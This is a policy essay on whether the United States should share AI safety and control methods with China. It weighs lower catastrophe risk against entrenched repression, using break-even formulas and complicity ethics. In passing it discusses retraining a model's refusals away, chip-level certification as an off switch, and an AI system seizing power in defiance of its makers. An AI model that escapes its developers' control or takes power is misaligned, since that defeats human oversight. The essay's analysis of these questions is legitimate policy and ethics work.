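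Models can probably learn enough law for simple cases. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. But a model can still break laws it has learned, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that today's alignment methods can't guarantee that an agent will obey any particular set of rules. Developers would need better methods to make law-following reliable, and a regime could use the same methods to make a model follow the Party instead of the law.

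### When the regime writes the law

Law-following AI might still do some good in an autocracy. Suppose the county police in the earlier example order their model to find petitioners, although national law gives every citizen the right to complain to the capital. A law-following model would refuse, and the woman who had lost her land could travel to the capital to complain. The central government might welcome this, since it often wants to know what county officials are hiding. Like a coded lock on a bomb, the limit would move power from the county to whoever writes national law.

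Training a model to follow the law wouldn't restrain the country's rulers. If they passed a law against "disturbing public order" and courts applied it to petitioners, the model would have no legal reason to refuse to help enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They prefer law to moral values chosen by AI companies because law has more legitimacy "in a republic", where voters choose the legislators and independent judges check their work. That reason doesn't apply to laws that a ruling party writes for itself.

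Law-following could make repression more thorough. A model might decide whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. In a country where judges nearly always side with the police, it would predict that the police will win. Participants in the workshop described by O'Keefe and colleagues also worried about perfect enforcement, in which machines apply rules that people had ignored for years. For example, local officers in an autocracy may rarely enforce a broad law against unapproved gatherings, but a model that never overlooked an offence would enforce it every time.

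A model could instead refuse to follow unjust laws, but somebody has to decide which laws are unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses laws that support slavery or genocide, and warns that AI that chose which laws to follow could weaken equal treatment and eventually the rule of law. The warning is reasonable in a democracy. An autocracy has less rule of law to weaken, but the regime would control the model's training and would be unlikely to teach it to judge the regime.

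*Position* (2026) proposes a narrower limit that applies regardless of the law: AI should not fabricate evidence, help with bribes, or help people escape legitimate courts. A police model with this limit would not invent a confession even if the law allowed the arrest. Beijing might accept the rule, because false evidence and bribery also help local officials deceive their superiors. But a security service could still do a great deal of harm with accurate evidence.

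The objection that the regime writes the law is weaker for weapons, because the laws of war are international and no government can rewrite them alone. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, many states have declared that their military AI must comply with these laws. A law-following drone might refuse to attack a harmless fishing boat even if its commander ordered the attack. Engineers would struggle to write such rules precisely, because deciding whether an attack is lawful can mean weighing likely civilian deaths against military advantage, and there is no formula for that. These laws mainly govern armed conflict, so they would protect the rival's foreign enemies much more than its own citizens.

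### Retraining and locked chips

A regime that had a model's weights could train away even good limits that a foreign developer had built in. Refusal training needs fairly few examples, and a security ministry could write a similar number that taught the model to comply instead. This retraining could leave most of the model's abilities intact.

A foreign company can better enforce limits on how its model is used if it keeps the model on its own servers. It can then refuse a police force's requests, close the force's account, and fix the model when somebody finds a way around the refusals. But this works only while the police want that company's service, and the Chinese state already blocks most foreign chatbots.

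O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a stronger barrier for the United States, using chips that run AI agents only if an official body has certified them as law-following. Apple similarly controls which apps people can install on an iPhone. On a Chinese police computer, the result would depend on who did the certifying. If Beijing did, it could approve its own police agents. If Washington did, Beijing would see the chip as a foreign off switch, as Pakistan suspected American nuclear locks were, and could use Huawei's chips instead, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Safe did.

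### Conditions on aid

The United States could also attach conditions to its help. It might share a tool for supervising AI agents only if China agreed to keep it away from the police, let inspectors check how officials used it, or report accidents. Countries did not always keep similar promises in Cold War arms agreements.

Whether a condition on help works depends largely on what the recipient can still lose. Let *G* be the value to a regime of breaking the condition, *q* the chance that the other side finds out, and *L* the value of the future help the regime would then lose. A regime that cares only about these gains and losses will break the condition when *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If police use of a tool is worth 5, future help is worth 30, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is 3, so the regime breaks the condition. Inspections that raised the chance of discovery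 to 40% would raise the expected loss to 12, and the regime would comply.

A training method is hard to protect with such a promise because the recipient keeps it after the relationship ends. Once Chinese engineers have learned how to make an agent obey, Washington can only withhold further help. Police use would also be hard to detect because finding it would require access to the offices an autocracy guards most closely. If China never needed help with the method again, *L* would be close to zero and the condition would be almost useless.

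Conditions on help are more likely to work when the help is ongoing and both sides can see a breach. Suppose China received warnings about American accidents but didn't report that a Chinese AI agent had attacked computers in several countries. The victims would probably find out, and Washington could then share less. The risk of losing warnings would give China a reason to report accidents, though it would do nothing for Chinese dissidents. Withholding a warning to punish China could also backfire by allowing an accident to spread back to the United States.

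American officials could also restrict who receives the help. Bucknall and colleagues write that researchers who work with foreign partners often have to check for military links and consult sanctions lists, but that few of these checks consider what a particular technology can do. A similar check could exclude institutes that work for the police. But the Chinese government can order a civilian laboratory to pass on what it has learned, so the check would mostly make the transfer to the police slower and more awkward.

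Sharing a narrow tool may be easier to control than relying on a broad promise. The more a tool depends on details of the dangerous job it was made for, the less of it the police can reuse. For example, American engineers could help a Chinese electricity company build software that monitors only voltages, switches and power flows, and blocks an AI agent from shutting down a substation. A police force could copy the general idea but would have to build a new system to supervise an agent that reads messages and orders arrests.

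## How can the safety gain be weighed against the added repression?

Sharing a narrow tool like the substation software involves little trade-off. But sharing a training method that makes any agent obey might prevent a disaster that kills people in many countries, and might also help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power for generations. Anyone deciding whether to share such a method needs a way to compare the two effects.

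### A break-even test

Suppose that sharing a method lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *p*, and that the catastrophe would do an amount of harm *L*. Sharing also raises the chance of entrenched repression by *r*, and entrenchment would do an amount of harm *R*. The expected gain is *p* × *L* and the expected cost is *r* × *R*. On these terms alone, the method is worth sharing when:

*pL* > *rR*, or equivalently *R*/*L* < *p*/*r*

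In the rearranged version, *R*/*L* is a moral judgment about how bad entrenchment is compared with the catastrophe, and *p*/*r* is a forecast of what the help would do.

Suppose the help lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point (*p*) and raises the chance of entrenchment by two points (*r*). Then *p*/*r* is a quarter, so the help is worth giving only if entrenchment is less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe scores 100 for harm, the help prevents an expected harm of 0.5. It adds an expected harm of 0.4 if entrenchment scores 20, which favours sharing, and 0.6 if entrenchment scores 30, which favours withholding.

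People disagree about how bad tyranny is, but this matters mainly for training methods and for supervision software that the police could reuse, because incident warnings add almost nothing to *r*.

China may well find a method without help, in which case *p* and *r* measure only the difference that getting it earlier makes. If both fall to a tenth of their former size, *p*/*r* is still a quarter. The decision matters less but comes out the same way, so "they will get it anyway" is not by itself an argument for sharing or for withholding. It changes the verdict only if one effect shrinks more than the other, as in these invented cases:

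| What would happen without help | *p* (points) | *r* (points) | Share if entrenchment is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| China never finds the method | 0.5 | 2 | 1/4 as bad as the catastrophe |
| China finds it soon, and both effects shrink equally | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1/4 as bad |
| China finds it soon, but after the most dangerous months | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 times as bad |
| China finds it before any very dangerous system exists, but after the police could have used it | 0.01 | 1 | 1/100 as bad |

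Getting a method a few months early will hardly affect who rules China in 2060, unless the police use those months to break up a movement that never recovers.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Nobody has measured *p* or *r*, and reasonable guesses differ greatly. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 2 points and *r* anywhere from 0.1 to 5, *p*/*r* could be anywhere from 1/100 to 20. An official could justify almost any decision by picking convenient figures from those ranges. The test is therefore more useful for showing what someone has to believe to support sharing than for deciding whether to share.

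People who can assign probabilities to their forecasts should average *p* and *r* separately before dividing. Suppose an official thinks two forecasts are equally likely. In one, *p* and *r* are both 1 point, so *p*/*r* is 1. In the other, *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 4, so *p*/*r* is 0.025. The average of the two ratios is about 0.51, but the average *p* is 0.55 and the average *r* is 2.5, which gives a break-even of 0.22. If the official considers entrenchment 0.4 times as bad as the catastrophe, averaging the ratios would lead to the wrong decision, because 0.4 is above the correct break-even but below 0.51.

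Either effect could also be negative. A method could raise the risk of catastrophe if it led China to deploy AI more boldly. If it has a 70% chance of lowering that risk by one point and a 30% chance of raising it by one point, the average *p* is only 0.4. And *r* would be negative if obedient AI gave the regime such a false sense of security that it missed a coming revolt.

This uncertainty is a reason to prefer help that the giver can stop, such as an exchange of warnings, over a training method that the recipient keeps. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, especially if a catastrophe is close.

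### Is permanent tyranny as bad as extinction?

The harm from entrenchment depends heavily on how long it lasts. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year will last 50 years on average, while one with a 0.1% chance will last 1,000. Even a small chance that a regime becomes nearly permanent can account for most of its expected lifetime. A regime with a 99% chance of lasting 50 years and a 1% chance of lasting 100,000 has an expected lifetime of about 1,050 years.

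The harm of extinction depends just as heavily on whether future people count. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone, as The New York Review of Books recounts. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction prevents all later generations from living, but he guessed that most people would disagree. Karnofsky writes in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* that preventing extinction might be like saving the 8 billion people alive now, 80 billion over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion who could ever be born.

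People who put extinction first tend to use the larger figures. They can add that survivors may recover from tyranny but not from extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death.

However, anyone who counts future generations should count them on both sides. Suppose entrenched repression takes away 20% of what makes a year of life worth living. China has about 1.4 billion people and the world about 8 billion, and suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. The harms, in billions of years of life, are then:

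| What the comparison includes | Entrenchment | Extinction | *R*/*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years of repression in China; extinction's effect on people alive today | 14 | 320 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 years of repression in China; extinction's effect on people alive today | 280 | 320 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 years of repression in China; 1,000 years of lost human life | 280 | 8,000 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 years of repression worldwide; 1,000 years of lost human life | 1,600 | 8,000 | 0.20 |

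The figure of 0.88 comes from an unfair comparison, because it counts the unborn people who would suffer under tyranny but not those whom extinction would prevent from living. If a worldwide tyranny covers the same people and centuries that extinction would erase, *R*/*L* is the share of life's worth that the tyranny takes away, here 20%. A regime that took away half would be half as bad as extinction, and one that made most lives worse than never having lived would be worse than extinction.

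People who rank permanent tyranny alongside extinction usually mean a worldwide regime of this kind. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, calls that outcome "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", because it would end any hope of improvement. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using a highly simplified calculation. It ranks the problem below its top priorities because several unlikely things would have to happen, not because the result would be less bad.

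Caplan thought a totalitarian regime's survival depended on succession, since new leaders may not share the old ones' convictions. A regime could shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. He therefore feared any technology that helped solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government. An obedient AI system that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes would be such a technology, and 80,000 Hours suggests that digital error correction could keep its goals from drifting.

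Even so, a Chinese regime that solved succession would still have rivals, so sharing one method with China falls far short of creating a permanent world tyranny. If the total chance of such a tyranny is below 1%, as the estimates above suggest, one shared method can hardly add two percentage points to it. An *r* of two points is more plausible for several decades of secure rule in one country, which would be much less harmful. A common mistake in using the break-even test is to multiply the chance of this milder outcome by the harm of a permanent world tyranny, which overstates the case against helping. Advocates of helping can make the opposite mistake by multiplying the chance of preventing ordinary accidents by the harm of extinction.

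A security threat can become an excuse for tyranny. In a 2008 post, Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday might lead countries to accept a world government that later turned totalitarian, and he argued that "moderation and inaction are underrated". His warning applies much more to a joint body that can inspect and punish everyone than to a channel for reporting accidents. He also wrote that, of the dangers he listed, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause, but AI was far less capable then.

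A loss of control might not cause extinction. If an AI system seized power but let people live, the comparison would be between its rule and rule by a person using AI. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, argues that the person's rule could plausibly be worse, because people fall far short of their own moral standards and current models are more patient and honest. In an online discussion under the same title, one commenter recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The behavior of current models and typical people is weak evidence here, because an AI system that had seized power would already have defied its makers, and a dictator is not a typical person.

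### Who gains and who pays

ASPI and the Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit that campaigns against dictatorship, argue that AI safety must include protection from government abuse, and that AI already carries out much of China's online censorship. In July 2026 the Human Rights Foundation (2026) urged caution about American cooperation with China on AI, but did not ask governments to rule it out. It said that pursuing AI guardrails must not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression. ASPI wants democracies to restrict exports of surveillance technology, which would be hard to reconcile with teaching the same customers how to make AI agents obey.

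To account for this objection, the test needs another term, *D*, for the harm from extra repression that occurs even if the regime never becomes entrenched. The condition for sharing becomes *pL* > *rR* + *D*. If a training method led to 5,000 more detentions a year for ten years, *D* would include 50,000 detentions. But lowering the chance of extinction by half a percentage point saves 40 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Almost any plausible *D* looks tiny by comparison, so a policy based only on totals would seldom give much weight to the people detained.

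Comparing totals also leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. People abroad would get most of the safety gain, while people in China would bear nearly all the added repression. The Chinese public would still share in that gain, since a catastrophe would kill them too.

With the same illustrative numbers, helping raises the chance that an average person in China will survive by half a percentage point, and the chance that they will live under entrenched repression by two points. If that repression would take away half the value of their life, the added risk is as bad as a one-point drop in their chance of survival, so they are worse off by the equivalent of half a point. People elsewhere gain the same half point without the added repression. The net loss across China's 1.4 billion people is equivalent to 7 million lives, and the gain across the 6.6 billion people elsewhere is equivalent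 to 33 million. The total favours helping by the equivalent of 26 million lives, even though the average person in China loses.

The balance could be different for the woman herself. If Chinese AI accidents were likely to hit Chinese cities hardest, the help might raise her chance of surviving by a full percentage point, enough to offset her loss from added repression. She might also think that entrenchment would change little in her daily life. The decision about what to accept is partly hers, but nobody can properly ask her. The Human Rights Foundation points out that China has silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who might have challenged its use of AI, so a lack of visible opposition does not show that people agree. Beijing's agreement to receive help cannot substitute for hers, because the government would gain from more repression.

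People in Chengdu haven't consented to Washington withholding help either, and they would die if that led to a catastrophe Washington could have prevented. Consent therefore can't settle the matter by itself, though many people think it worse to contribute to a harm than to fail to prevent one. American officials could at least consult Chinese exiles and people who have been targets of surveillance. Exiles may be more hostile to the regime than people who stayed, but officials would hear from some of the people the policy would harm.

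### Complicity in a training method

In a hypothetical case, engineers from an American laboratory spend three months teaching a Chinese laboratory an unpublished way to train AI agents to stay within their instructions and accept shutdown. The US government approves, and everyone involved wants to prevent the loss of control over an agent. The Americans know that the Chinese laboratory's parent company also supplies software to the police. A year later, the police use AI agents trained with the method to identify the organisers of a tenants' protest, then detain them.

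In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin hold that people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or should know, both that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. They can be complicit even if they don't want the wrong to happen. If the Americans knew, or should have known, that police would use the method this way, they are complicit in the arrests. That gives them "a case to answer", but they may still have done the right thing.

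Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is, how much the contribution matters, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary with examples from technology, writes this as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The Americans don't share the police's purpose, so the term for shared purpose is zero, but their good intentions don't reduce the other term. Their contribution is smaller because other people made several decisions between the lessons and the arrests, and smaller still if the police would soon have got the method elsewhere. It is more serious because the Americans can't take the method back. In the same summary, a researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm counts as a contributor to later abuses, while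 consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime count as taking part in the wrong themselves. The Americans would also be taking part if they stayed on to tune the agents that hunt for organisers.

Aid workers faced a similar problem after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Perpetrators of the genocide took control of refugee camps in neighbouring countries, where they diverted aid and used the refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin conclude that medical and logistical help was justified at the height of a cholera epidemic, even though it strengthened the perpetrators. But Lepora and Goodin also describe decisions that gave the militias extra power. For example, the UN refugee agency had camp leaders compile the food distribution lists, which made it easy to steal food. Keeping the militias out when the camps were set up would have prevented much of the abuse.

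The Rwandan case is easier to defend in one respect, because the aid kept alive the same refugees whom the militias abused. In the training case, the Americans are protecting themselves as well as others, and the detained tenants get only a small share of the added safety.

The Americans foresee the harm of the tenants' detention but do not intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains this distinction with two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians. Many people condemn only the first bomber, even if the same number die. In its traditional form, the doctrine permits an act with a bad effect if the act itself is acceptable, the person does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important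 enough to justify the bad one.

Teaching engineers how to control AI agents is acceptable in itself, and the Americans don't want anyone arrested. It is harder to say whether the arrests are only a side effect, because they depend on the same obedience that prevents accidents. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn offered one way to address it, which is to ask whether a plan works by involving the victims. This plan does not, since it would prevent just as many accidents if there were no protesters in China. Suppose instead that Washington offered Beijing better AI agents for policing in exchange for signing a safety agreement. The agreement would then depend on the agents' usefulness against protesters, so the Americans would be using the added repression as a means, and the deal would be impermissible under the doctrine of double effect.

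The label "side effect" may be biased, though. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Supporters of the training programme may therefore call the arrests a side effect because they already think the programme is justified, and critics may call them intentional because they think it isn't.

Even if the added repression is only a side effect, the safety gain must outweigh it, so the break-even test still applies. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds the requirement that people who cause foreseen harm accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. Suppose the training method lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and raises the risk of entrenchment by 2, while a narrower supervising tool lowers the first by 0.4 and raises the second by only 0.1. If catastrophe scores 100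 for harm and entrenchment scores 2, the training method has the larger net benefit, at 0.46 against 0.398. Walzer's requirement would still favour the narrower tool, because choosing it gives up a little safety to spare the Chinese public most of the added danger. He doesn't specify how much safety to give up for a given reduction in harm, so someone has to judge that.

The United States could be right to share the training method if nothing else would work and the danger was great enough. Lepora and Goodin argue that the contribution to wrongdoing would still count against the United States. It would then have reason to help the people it had put at risk, for example by offering asylum to organisers who escaped or paying for tools that get around Chinese censorship.
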